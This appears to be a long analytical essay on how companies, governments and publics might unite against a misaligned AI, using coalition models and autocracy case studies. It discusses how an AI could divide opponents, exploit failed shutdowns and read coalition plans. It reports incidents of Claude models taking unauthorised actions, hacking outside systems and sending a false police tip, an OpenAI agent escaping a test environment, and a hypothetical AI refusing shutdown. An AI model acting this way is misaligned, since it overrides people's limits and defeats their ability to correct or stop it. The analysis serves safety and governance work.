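The first part of the table shows this calculation for an opponent four times as strong as the movement, and the second part shows it for an opponent half as strong.

| Parts in the movement | Wins a battle, *s* = 4 | Wins the conflict, *s* = 4 | Wins a battle, *s* = 0.5 | Wins the conflict, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
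| 1 | 33% | 14.3% | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 20% | 5.9% | 67% | 80% |
| 4 | 11% | 1.6% | 50% | 67% |

In this model, splitting a movement makes each part weaker and so less likely to win any given battle, but it also lets the movement survive more defeats. A fully united movement is finished if it loses its first battle. Against a weak opponent, surviving a defeat can be worth more than the lost strength, so two parts do slightly better than one. Against a strong opponent, the movement will lose most battles anyway, and its best hope is to fight each one at full strength. Park and Tegmark prove that full unity is best whenever the opponent is strong enough.

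Under the same formula, a united movement can become less likely to win when its opponent splits. Against a united opponent four times as strong, the movement has a 20% chance of winning. If the opponent splits in two, the chance falls to 14.3%, because the opponent can now survive a defeat as well. The chance returns to 20% when the opponent has four parts and reaches 50% when it has eight. Park and Tegmark regard whistleblowers inside AI companies as a way of dividing the other side, but by their formula a single split in a strong opponent could reduce the movement's chance of winning.

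That result deserves little weight, because the model treats every part as a complete fighting force and keeps the odds of each battle the same however many battles the side has already lost. A real organisation that splits in two rarely gains an extra chance to fight. The general lesson that unity matters most to the weaker side is more plausible.

### Five reasons to stay out

Even if unity would help the movement, each member has to decide whether it is worth the trouble. In the model, a member pays a cost *c* at the start if the movement unites, and receives a benefit *b* in every later period if the movement wins. Members care less about benefits that are further away, at a discount rate that can be written *d*. If uniting raises the chance of winning from *q*₀ to *q*₁, a member gains from it when

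(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *b* / (*e*^*d* − 1) > *c*.

Suppose someone would lose 1 unit by joining and gain 1 unit a year from victory, and discounts the future at 5% a year. Victory is then worth about 19.5 units to them. If uniting two parts into one raises the chance of winning from 5.9% to 14.3%, as in the table, the expected gain is about 1.6 units. That is more than the loss from joining, so this person joins.

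Park and Tegmark derive five weaknesses from the condition, each of which can reverse the decision. Myopia is caring too little about the future. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected gain falls to 0.8 and the same person stays out. Naivety is underestimating how much harm the opponent's victory would do. If the person believed it would do half as much harm as it really would, the gain would again seem to be only about 0.8. Collaborationism is the belief that one would benefit from the opponent's victory, which makes *b* negative. Someone who believes this stays out even if joining requires no sacrifice.

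The two remaining weaknesses are misjudgments of the opponent's strength. Defeatism is believing the opponent is so strong that nothing will help. Someone who thinks it is 20 times as strong as the movement would expect unity to raise the chance of winning from 0.2% to 0.9%, for a gain of about 0.1. Complacency is the opposite error. Someone who thinks the opponent is half as strong as the movement would expect to win four times out of five without uniting.

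Since defeatism and complacency lead to the same behaviour, correcting one could cause the other. A campaign that persuaded complacent people of an AI's power might also convince them that resistance was pointless. In the example, moving from two parts to one adds the most, 13 percentage points, when the opponent is about twice as strong, and adds little when the opponent is far stronger or weaker. This resembles the middle band of the previous section, in which an AI is too strong for any one actor but not for all of them together.

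Park and Tegmark collected, as evidence, public statements by people in the AI industry that would encourage each weakness in anyone who believed them. For complacency, they cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. For collaborationism, they cite the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who told an audience in 2023 that people should not resist succession by AI. Park and Tegmark accept that such statements do not prove an intention to divide anyone. The statements also do not show that listeners became less willing to cooperate, which they would need to show to support the model.

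Most of the weaknesses could affect resistance to a misaligned AI as well as to an industry, but collaboration would work differently. A person who helps to automate other people's jobs may get rich, and the courts will protect the money. Someone who helped an AI take over would have to trust it to keep its promises once it no longer needed them. The AI would have to convince people that it would do so, or offer a reward they could enjoy before the takeover.

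Naivety, defeatism and complacency are mistakes, so better information should correct them. But in Weingast's game, the favoured subject, B, knows exactly what everyone will earn and stays out because B earns more that way. If an AI gave some people real advantages at the expense of others, warning those who benefited would not be enough to make them resist.

### Would an AI attack one group at a time?

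Park and Tegmark assume that the battles come one after another. They support the assumption with military history, such as Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796–97, in which his 38,000 men beat 52,000 by separating the Piedmontese from the Austrians and defeating each in turn. The divided side lost in all three of their military cases, so the cases illustrate the danger of division but don't show how often it leads to defeat.

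Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, explain why an attacker would proceed this way. Their model has one attacker and two possible victims, and only the attacker knows how much each victim is worth to it. The first victim can surrender or fight. If it fights, the second sees this and can join. Fighting together is better for the victims than surrendering, and surrendering is better than fighting alone.

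Nobody bribes the second victim, and it can wait to see whether the first fights before deciding whether to join. If it knew it was the next target, it would join, and the first victim would fight knowing help was coming. Openly attacking both at once would therefore unite them. Attacking one first is at least as good for the attacker, because the other may conclude that the quarrel doesn't concern it. The Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi called this method "salami tactics", removing opponents slice by slice while each remaining group could hope it was not next.

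The more harm fighting does, the more certain the second victim must be that it will be next before it joins the first. In an example from Che and colleagues, the attacker has a 20% chance of beating the two together, and fighting does a victim 40% as much harm as being conquered would. The expected harm from joining is therefore 60% of the harm from conquest (20% from the risk of defeat plus 40% from fighting), so the second victim joins only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that it will be next.

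The model's most surprising result is that victims can be easier to divide when the attacker loses more by attacking. When an attacker loses little, it will strike almost any target, so the first attack suggests that more will follow. When an attack brings a large loss or breaks a strong taboo, people assume the attacker had a special reason for it. In the example, increasing the loss to just over a quarter of a victim's highest possible value to the attacker raises the chance of an attack from zero to about 94%, because the second victim no longer comes to help.

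People who thought a serious attack by an AI almost unthinkable might blame the first one on a fault in one product or the carelessness of one company. But copies of a single AI system may be running in thousands of organisations, so what one copy does to one organisation would be strong evidence of what the others might do. In Che and colleagues' model, victims whose fates are closely linked are harder to divide. Both points about AI are inferences, since they write about states and rulers.

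Their work also suggests that naivety can be harder to correct than ignorance. They consider a second victim that knows the real danger but takes comfort in a milder view of it. If it cares as much about feeling safe as about being safe, and can convince itself that the risk is half what it really is, it joins the resistance only when its true chance of being next exceeds 80%, rather than the 60% that would otherwise be enough. They also describe victims who imagine that staying neutral will earn the attacker's goodwill, although in the model it earns them nothing.

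Park and Tegmark's model assumes that battles happen one at a time, and this assumption is weakest for an AI that could act in many places at once. A sudden attack on everyone would remove all doubt about who was threatened, but people might have no time to organise. The model also allows a movement to win back what it has lost, which would be impossible after an AI takeover.

### Does everyone have to agree?

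In Park and Tegmark's model, a single member can veto greater unity. They reason that joining a coalition is voluntary, but that explains only why nobody can force a member to join. The others could still go ahead without the member who refuses. Requiring everyone to agree can make a coalition much less likely. If ten possible members each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all ten will agree only 35% of the time, while at least seven will agree 99% of the time. Someone who wanted to prevent the coalition would have to win over one member if all ten had to agree, but four if seven were enough.

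Although the veto makes unity look too difficult in this respect, it also makes unity look too easy in another. Members pay only if everyone agrees, so nobody who votes for unity can end up resisting alone and losing out, as subject A can. Nobody can free-ride either, because one refusal stops the whole plan. Both problems return when a coalition can proceed without some of its members.

A coalition against an AI could do without more of its members for some tasks than for others. If several companies each had a copy of a dangerous system, an agreement to shut it down would fail if even one company kept its copy running. But a legislature can pass a law even when a large minority opposes it.

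## Did unity defeat autocrats, and what did near misses cost?

A count that Ong cites suggests that opposition coalitions win against autocrats more often than divided oppositions do. It is less clear how much of that difference is due to unity, and a coalition that narrowly loses can leave its members worse off than before.

### The statistical case for coalitions

The best-known evidence comes from *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* (Howard and Roessler, 2006), which examines why some unfair elections still leave a country more democratic. It covers 50 elections held between 1990 and 2002, excluding each country's first multiparty election and any election in which the winner took more than 70% of the vote. An election counted as liberalizing if the country's score rose that year by at least one point on the Freedom House ratings and three on the Polity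 ratings, two long-running measures of democracy. The strongest predictor of liberalization was the opposition's decision to form a coalition.

Howard and Roessler illustrate this with Kenya, where a coalition of regional and ethnic parties ended decades of one-party dominance in 2002. But the opposition also benefited from a weakened ruling party. Term limits barred President Daniel arap Moi from running again, and his choice of successor split the party.

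*Presidential Succession and Democratic Transitions* (Baturo, 2007) separated the two by extending the data to 90 presidential elections, including very one-sided ones. Unity still raised the chance of a democratic breakthrough, but the president's absence from the ballot also made a large difference. Breakthroughs followed 12 of the 23 elections in which the sitting president did not run, and 8 of the 67 in which the president did. With all other factors at their averages, Baturo estimated that the chance of a breakthrough was 8% and that the president's absence added about 35 percentage points.

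An AI has no term limit and does not grow old, so people opposing one could not count on such a moment. Developers do replace their systems, but a replacement would help only if it did not share the old system's goals.

### Do coalitions form because the ruler is weak?

*Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election* (Wahman, 2012), a larger study, examined 251 elections in 86 countries between 1973 and 2004. United oppositions won more often, but oppositions were also more likely to unite when they had a realistic chance of winning, so it is unclear how much the coalitions themselves achieved.

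Joining a coalition means giving up candidates and promises, so parties are readier to join when they think the ruler might lose. This creates a problem of reversed causation. If weak rulers attract coalitions and also tend to lose elections, coalitions will appear to cause defeats even if they contribute nothing.

An invented example shows how large the illusion could be. Suppose 100 weak rulers and 100 strong ones each face one election. The weak rulers lose 40% of the time and the strong ones 5%, whether or not their opponents unite. Oppositions unite against 80 of the weak rulers and 20 of the strong ones. The united oppositions win 33 of their 100 elections, and the divided ones win 12 of theirs. Unity looks almost three times as effective as division, although it has no effect.

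Real coalitions probably do have some effect. In Senegal's 2000 election, President Abdou Diouf led the first round but fell short of a majority. Baturo recounts that the opposition united only then. Moustapha Niasse, a former minister, backed Abdoulaye Wade in exchange for the post of prime minister, and Wade won the second round. Diouf's weakness brought his opponents together, but he had been ahead of each of them separately, so their agreement probably mattered too.

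Parties also have good reasons to stay apart when the ruler looks safe. A study of Kenya in *Uniting Against Autocrats* (Wahman, 2012) describes how a party based on one ethnic group can run alone, win seats in its home region, and confirm its leader as the group's main representative. If the party has no real chance of governing, it gains little by giving up these advantages to join a coalition. Companies and governments that saw no chance of stopping an AI might likewise prefer to keep the benefits of using it.

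If the same pattern holds for AI, people would find it hardest to unite when they most needed to. A strong AI might face no coalition, even if it never bribed or threatened anyone. An AI that only looked strong could also face none, because of the defeatism that Park and Tegmark describe. The number of past coalitions that beat weak autocrats would therefore be a poor guide to how many would form against a strong AI.

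A separate analysis of 111 elections gives one reason to be more hopeful. Wahman found that coalitions were also more likely when opposition parties had a policy agenda clearly different from the government's. Some coalitions therefore seem to form partly around a shared aim, not just the prospect of office. Avoiding an AI takeover could be such an aim.

### What happens after a coalition wins

Wahman also found that the democratic gains were short-lived and mostly limited to elections the opposition won. Part of the gain may come from how democracy is measured, because ratings tend to rise when a government loses an election, whatever its successor does next.

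Kenya's winning coalition fell apart in 2005, before a referendum on a new constitution. The next election brought serious irregularities and unprecedented ethnic violence. Wahman explains such disappointments by comparing the opposition to a football team. A team that suffers from a biased referee wants a fair one, even if it cares little about the integrity of the game. Once the opposition takes office, the bias favours it, and it has less reason to complain.

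Choi and Shen-Bayh (2025), in *How Oppositions Turn Authoritarian*, found the same problem in Africa. In more than 40 elections there since 1990, an opposition candidate beat a president who had been weakening democracy. Democracy then stagnated or declined in half of these cases. The winners inherited obedient courts and legislatures, and they had learned from years of repression how to use them.

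A coalition that took control of a dangerous AI could face a similar temptation. Its members would have agreed that the AI should not have power over them, but each might see advantages in directing it. This is one reason to agree before the contest what will happen to the AI afterwards.

### The danger of almost winning

Many coalitions lose, some so badly that the ruler barely notices them. In *When you come at the king*, Samet (2024) argues that coming close to winning can be more dangerous than losing badly.

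*A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a summary of the article by CDDRL, a Stanford University research centre, says that Samet analysed 286 elections between 1990 and 2022 in which the same authoritarian leader or party had ruled for at least ten years. Oppositions formed coalitions in 58 of the 286 elections, and power changed hands in 28 of the 286. At least 30 of the 58 coalitions therefore failed, even if coalitions were behind every change of power.

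Coalitions did win far more votes, with a median share of 36% compared with 13% for individual parties. Some of this gap may be simple addition, since three parties with 12% each have 36% between them before they persuade any new voters. Those combined votes are still useful to a coalition trying to win an election.

Samet then looked at how democracy changed after elections that the ruler survived. It tended to improve where the opposition had done moderately well, but fell sharply as the opposition's share of the vote approached 50%. Samet calls these close contests "nearly stunning elections", and found that the damage lasted into at least the medium term and grew over time.

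After a near miss, the ruler knows how popular the opposition has become and still controls the state, so he has both a reason to crack down and the chance to do it. A ruler who wins easily has less reason to crack down, and one who loses power may have a strong reason but no longer commands the police.

The links with repression and election fraud, measured separately, were somewhat weaker than the link with democracy as a whole. CDDRL suggests this may be because rulers have other tools, such as reducing the number of elected seats or keeping opponents off state media.

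It is also hard to know how much of the decline the near miss caused. Some rulers survive a close election by cheating, and rulers willing to cheat are probably more willing to crack down anyway. Because the analysis covers only rulers who survived, it may include many of the most ruthless ones. But events in Cambodia followed the sequence Samet describes.

### Cambodia from 2013 to 2018

Cambodia's opposition was divided during the 2000s, partly because Prime Minister Hun Sen worked to divide it. Its strongest party won 22% of the vote in 2008. In 2012 the two main opposition leaders, Sam Rainsy and Kem Sokha, merged their parties into the Cambodia National Rescue Party. Before the 2013 election, Hun Sen was confident enough to pardon Rainsy, who was in exile, and invite him home.

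The merged party came much closer to winning than Hun Sen had expected. The ruling party claimed 49% of the vote to the opposition's 44%, according to *Reassessing Cambodia’s Patronage System(s) and the End of Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020). The opposition alleged fraud, refused to take its seats in parliament and led mass protests. The state responded with violence, but Hun Sen also made concessions, including a reform of the election commission. For a while, the near miss seemed to have moved Cambodia towards democracy.

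By 2015 this had changed. Hun Sen's bodyguards beat opposition lawmakers in public, and he withdrew Rainsy's pardon. A survey firm hired by the government found that the opposition had become even more popular since 2013, and the opposition then did well in the 2017 local elections. CDDRL reports Samet's view that these elections were the last straw.

Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the united party on 16 November 2017, according to Kyoto Review's *Undermining the Integrity of Elections in Cambodia*, and prosecutors charged Kem Sokha with treason. Nineteen small parties still ran in the 2018 election. Chum and Heiduk report in *Cambodia* that the ruling party claimed 76% of the vote and all 125 seats.

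The effects outlasted that election. In 2023, before another tightly controlled vote, The Cambodia Daily's *Cambodia democracy dream fades as Hun Sen eyes election walkover* described a tuk-tuk driver who had campaigned for the united party ten years earlier among crowds of tens of thousands. He still had a photograph of himself in the party's colours, but he now had no such campaign to join.

Opposition coalitions cannot safely aim for a moderately good result. Cambodia's opposition could not know in advance how many votes would win concessions and how many would frighten Hun Sen into ending real competition. Samet does not conclude that oppositions should stop forming coalitions.

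### Defeats that led to victories

In other countries, oppositions have lost and come back stronger. Malaysia's opposition won 89 of 222 seats in 2013 and 122 in 2018, according to Good Authority's *The Malaysian election results were a surprise*. In *From political novices to strategists*, Ajwang and Lugano (2025) argue that opposition leaders in sub-Saharan Africa learn to work together through repeated elections.

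Elections show how much support each party has. Before an election, every leader can claim to be the most popular, and nobody can prove otherwise. Afterwards, the results make it easier to agree on who should lead a coalition and what the others should get. Leaders who have been through several elections also know more about negotiating with each other and winning votes outside their own ethnic groups.

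In Türkiye, by contrast, a broad coalition failed to unseat President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in 2023, but its largest member, the Republican People's Party, won the nationwide local elections on its own less than a year later. Şar and Musil (2026), in *Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone*, see the same pattern in Hungary, where a six-party coalition lost in 2022 and a single party won in 2026.

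They argue that the Turkish coalition united party leaders without uniting their voters. Secular voters hesitated to support religious conservatives on the Republican People's Party's lists, and conservatives disliked voting for anyone on those lists. Seeking support from the main pro-Kurdish party also drove many nationalists to a protest party. A pact between AI companies or governments could have a similar weakness if their staff or citizens did not accept it.

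After the defeat, the Republican People's Party replaced its leader and pointed to its record of running Istanbul and Ankara. It still wanted some cooperation in 2024, but a nationalist party turned it down and most of the other parties ran their own candidates. With the opposition divided, many voters decided that only the largest opposition party could beat Erdoğan's party, and they achieved much of the unity that party leaders had failed to arrange.

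Two countries are too few to overturn the wider evidence for coalitions. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2024 that broad coalitions had done significantly better than divided oppositions in similar elections over the previous decade. The Turkish victory was also only local and left Erdoğan in control of the state. By 2026, riot police were storming the winning party's headquarters to enforce a court order, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Turkey*. The campaign against the party had accelerated after the Hungarian opposition's victory. So Erdoğan's government seems to have learned from the Hungarian election, and winning only local power exposed the Turkish opposition to much the same danger as a near miss.

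### Would people get a second chance against an AI?

Suppose several companies and governments tried to shut down an AI they no longer trusted, but failed to stop every copy. We can only infer whether they could try again, because the studies above are all about human rulers.

The pessimistic case starts from Samet's explanation. If the AI survived with enough power to retaliate, it would have the reason and the means to prevent another attempt. It might also have learned which organisations took part, which hesitated, and how they had planned to act. Hun Sen let Rainsy return because he underestimated a united opposition, and he did not repeat the mistake. An AI that had relied on people remaining divided could likewise stop relying on that division.

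Organising a better attempt can give the ruler useful information. CDDRL's *Resisting Electoral Authoritarianism*, a summary of Samet's later work on opposition strategies, notes that stronger party organisation produces lists of members, candidates and branches, which help the ruler target them. A coalition that assigned clear responsibilities for shutting down an AI would create similar records, and the AI might be able to read them.

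A failed attempt could also make people less willing to try again. In Hungary and Türkiye, defeat discredited the idea of opposition unity, according to Şar and Musil. If a shutdown disrupted hospitals and businesses and the AI survived, the public might refuse to accept another shutdown, especially if the evidence of danger was still disputed. Even if people later stopped that AI, other systems could learn from published accounts of what had gone wrong.

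The optimistic case starts from the same explanation, because an AI without the power to retaliate could do little to exploit a failure. Suppose a group of companies agreed to suspend a weak but misbehaving system, and one of them missed the deadline. The system's developer could still switch it off the next day, and the group would have learned that one member was unreliable, or that a regulator lacked the authority it thought it had. Repeated elections teach opposition parties what their partners can deliver in a similar way.

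Early failures would therefore be most useful while people could still stop the system by other means. But people might have no reason to attempt a shutdown that early. In the Cold Takes scenario discussed earlier, AIs behave well until they are strong enough to act together. Lessons from weak systems might also be misleading, since a coalition could get used to coordinating by methods that a more capable AI could read or disrupt.

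The choice between acting early and waiting depends on how much a failure would harm the next attempt. Let *p* be the chance that an early attempt succeeds, and *q* the chance that a later one succeeds after the first has failed. The chance that at least one succeeds is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

Suppose an early attempt has a 30% chance of success, while waiting to prepare for a single later attempt gives a 50% chance. If an early failure cut the later chance to 10%, trying early would give only a 37% chance overall, so waiting would be better. If people learned enough from the failure to raise the later chance to 60%, the overall chance would be 72%. In this example, trying early is better if *q*, the chance of success after an early failure, is above about 29%.

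However, the AI could grow stronger while people wait. If a single later attempt's chance of success fell to 30% or less, waiting would be no better than acting at once, even if an early failure ruled out a second attempt. Oppositions face a similar problem with rulers who are dismantling democracy. A study of 15 countries, described in Good Authority's *US democracy is under attack*, found that early action was crucial and that after two electoral cycles it was often too late.

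After losing in 2023, Türkiye's Republican People's Party still had its organisation, its mayors and its right to stand in elections. Cambodia's opposition, by contrast, had merged into one party, so a single court ruling could remove it. A coalition against an AI might likewise recover more easily from a failure if its members kept their own staff, computers and legal powers. But those members could also make separate deals, which would make the coalition easier to divide.

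## What would do the work of an election date?

People can choose between an early attempt and a later one only if they can agree on when to act. Oppositions in electoral autocracies seldom have to settle this themselves because the election calendar sets the date, but people worried about an AI have no such calendar.

### What an election fixes

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people how they would meet someone in New York City if they hadn't agreed on a place or time and couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is better than eleven o'clock only because each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such answers focal points, and an election date is a focal point that a whole country shares.

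An election also gives people a simple choice and a public result. *Information, Elections, and Political Change* (Pop-Eleches and Robertson, 2015) describes an election as a series of tests on known dates. The ruler has to control who registers, get through the campaign, produce a good result and have courts and officials confirm it. At each stage, people may learn that the ruler is weaker or stronger than they thought, and they adjust their plans for the next one. Pop-Eleches and Robertson expected elections to matter most where people had previously known least about the ruler's real support. In data covering 1992 to 2008, they found that elections made change more likely, but some regimes became freer and others clamped down, so a focal event does not in itself favour the opposition.

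Fraud can make an election an even stronger focal event. The political scientist Joshua Tucker explained why in *Enough!* (2007), a paper on the protests that toppled governments in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2000 and 2005. People under such governments have many grievances, but at different times. A shopkeeper who pays a bribe on Tuesday gains little by protesting alone on Wednesday. A stolen election wrongs millions of people on the same night. Each of them can expect others to protest too, which lowers the risk of punishment and raises the chance of success, and they all know what to demand.

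Tucker's main cases are successes, though. Crowds also gathered after disputed elections in Azerbaijan in 2005 and Belarus in 2006, and the police dispersed them.

### Chile's yes-or-no vote

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a coup in 1973. From 1983 his opponents organised repeated days of national protest, which failed to remove him. His own constitution eventually gave them a better opportunity. It required the commanders of the armed forces to name a single candidate for the presidential term beginning in March 1989, whom voters would accept or reject. If voters rejected the candidate, Chile would hold an open presidential election the year after the vote.

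The opposition therefore knew years in advance roughly when the vote would come. The authorities opened new voter registers in February 1987, and a year later more than a dozen parties formed a coalition for the No. On 30 August 1988 the commanders named Pinochet as their candidate and set the vote for 5 October. In September each side had 15 minutes of television a night. About 97% of registered voters took part, and the No won 56% of the valid votes. The coalition's candidate, Patricio Aylwin, won the presidential election in December 1989 and took office in March 1990.

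The yes-or-no question made it easier to unite. Voting no did not require anyone to agree on a president or a programme, so Christian Democrats and Socialists who had been bitter opponents before the coup could campaign for the same answer. Some of Pinochet's opponents had wanted to boycott the vote, because taking part seemed to mean accepting his constitution. That position became harder to defend as the date approached, since a boycott would have helped the Yes.

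A date and a simple question were not enough on their own. Chileans had also voted yes or no on the constitution in September 1980, without electoral registers. The government announced that 67% had approved, and its opponents had no good way to show otherwise. In 1988 the opposition had registers, television time and its own tally of the results.

Pinochet had accepted the 1988 vote years beforehand and expected to win it. The equivalent for AI would be for companies and governments to agree on a test while each still expected to pass it. But Pinochet's own constitution provided for the vote in Chile, while people who wanted a test for AI would have to arrange it themselves.

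### Waiting for others to move

Soldiers deciding whether to join a coup face a similar problem without an election date. As Good Authority explains, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats coups as coordination problems in *Seizing Power* (2014). He rejects the idea that they succeed because they have the most guns or the most support. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting each other, so their choice depends mostly on what they expect other soldiers to do. Plotters therefore seize the main radio station to announce that they have already won. Soldiers who doubt the announcement may still go along with it if they expect everyone else to.

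Singh spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about coups in Ghana, where Jerry Rawlings took power with fewer than a dozen armed men. The government had broadcast warnings about Rawlings and pleas not to cooperate with him, which made it look weak. A government that begged people to stop using a dangerous AI might likewise persuade them that the AI was already winning.

This logic may not carry over from one setting to another. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues that game theory has to be combined with an understanding of the society concerned. A broadcast means something different where bloodless coups are routine than it would have meant in Chile in 1973, where a coup broke with a long democratic tradition. People have no tradition of AI emergencies, so it is hard to predict which event they would recognise as the signal.

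The economist Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) explains how support can stay hidden and then appear suddenly. People often express the opinion they think others hold. In a 1970s study Kuran cites, 18% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 47% believed that most white Americans did. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act openly before that person will.

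Suppose ten people will each join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 protests alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, and this continues until all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still protest, but nobody else would be willing to join just one other person. An observer who saw only the results would think the first group was furious and the second content, even though their opinions are almost identical.

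A focal event can overcome the gap without changing anyone's threshold. If everyone expects at least two others to act on a certain date, the first person and the two with a threshold of 2 all turn out. Those three are enough to bring in the person with a threshold of 3, and eventually all ten take part.

The example also shows that an AI might need to do very little to prevent resistance, since making one person slightly more cautious was enough. But it was enough only because each step depended on one person. With twenty people, two at each threshold, everyone would still join even if both people at threshold 1 became more cautious in the same way, because two people would act at the start. A coalition against an AI would therefore be safer with several members ready to move first. Real people also pay more attention to colleagues and neighbours than to a national total, so resistance could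 spread widely in one company or country without reaching the next.

### Would a serious incident unite people?

An AI could do something so harmful that people everywhere would respond at once. The incidents that came to light in 2026 were much less clear-cut.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unauthorised actions during tests and internal use. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required payment or an access token, got around limits on a browsing tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

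In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model sent the tip on 18 July, and the website marked it as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October.

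The victims of a stolen election, by contrast, know on election night that somebody has wronged them and that millions of others have the same complaint. The false tip did little harm, and for weeks nobody outside the company could complain because nobody there knew about it. Even afterwards, people could disagree about whether to blame the model for lying, the instructions, or the company's monitoring. It was not obvious what a crowd should demand, and Anthropic had already turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

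More serious incidents were also open to dispute. In a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. But according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

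Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. A configuration mistake had left them connected. The false information may not fully explain the attacks, because when researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic concluded that the models' actions were misaligned but narrow in scope, and noted that the models had not tried to hide evidence.

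One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. People cannot rally on the night of an incident if the AI's own developer doesn't discover it until seven months later.

The incidents led to some action. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some releases, paused some training, and signed a joint letter on pacing AI development, but that neither was stopping. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) recounts that OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its strongest models in September, when one of its AI agents got out of a closed test environment. OpenAI could see that danger itself and had the authority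 to act, so it did not need to wait for a coalition.

A disaster that killed many people would probably be less ambiguous. But a coalition could not know the date in advance and prepare for it, and a capable AI with hostile aims would have good reason to avoid causing a disaster too early. The incidents people see may come mostly from clumsy systems, in which case responding to them would be poor practice for dealing with a careful one.

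### Why a shared limit is hard to draw

People could instead agree beforehand on a level of AI ability that should make them stop. Similarly, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

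A limit needs a measure, and Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better predictions. Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores so that others could start comparing.

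The proposal left open several things that an election settles. Constantin notes that it did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit. It did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

Within days, on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but listed three drawbacks. First, perplexity does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same pretraining score but rated 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score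 than o3 but rated 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on pretraining would have stopped the less capable model first.

Kaplan also warned that a developer could easily change its training methods to make the score look worse without weakening the model. If companies faced a limit only on pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

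Evidence from models with downloadable weights supports the first concern. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimates that among models with the same perplexity, overall ability still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If this held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if a cap led a company to put all its effort into other kinds of improvement.

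The scores are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test data and on how each model splits text into units. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers the measure useful and suggests looking first at changes between models from the same family. That would help track one company's progress but would not give rival companies a common threshold.

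Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they also give people more to argue about, since a model might exceed the limit on one and not on the others. Schelling saw the same difficulty in war, where enemies can follow a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom.

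A line therefore has to be clear as well as accurate, and a crude measure might coordinate people better than a sophisticated one. But the gaming problem Kaplan raises is more serious than inaccuracy. If a developer can change its own score at will, nobody else can tell whether it has crossed the line, and the line is then more like Chile's 1980 vote than its 1988 vote.

### Deadlines and refused shutdowns

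A treaty deadline would be closer to an election date. Suppose governments agreed that on a certain day they would suspend every AI system above some level of ability unless inspectors had approved it. Anyone who wanted to keep a system running would have to make the case for it, and the others would not have to agree again that it was dangerous. Similarly, under Chile's constitution, a No vote led automatically to an open election.

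Governments can postpone deadlines, and each might press for a delay if it thought its rivals would ignore the date. The commitments companies had made by late 2026 were looser. Altman, quoted by thezvi, describes the White House Accords, an agreement in which AI companies promised to establish safety standards and best practices. A promise to write standards does not commit anyone to act on a particular day.

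A refused shutdown might be the nearest thing to a stolen election. People would have given an order they had a right to give, and the AI would have disobeyed it. The question of whether it stopped would be as simple as Chile's.

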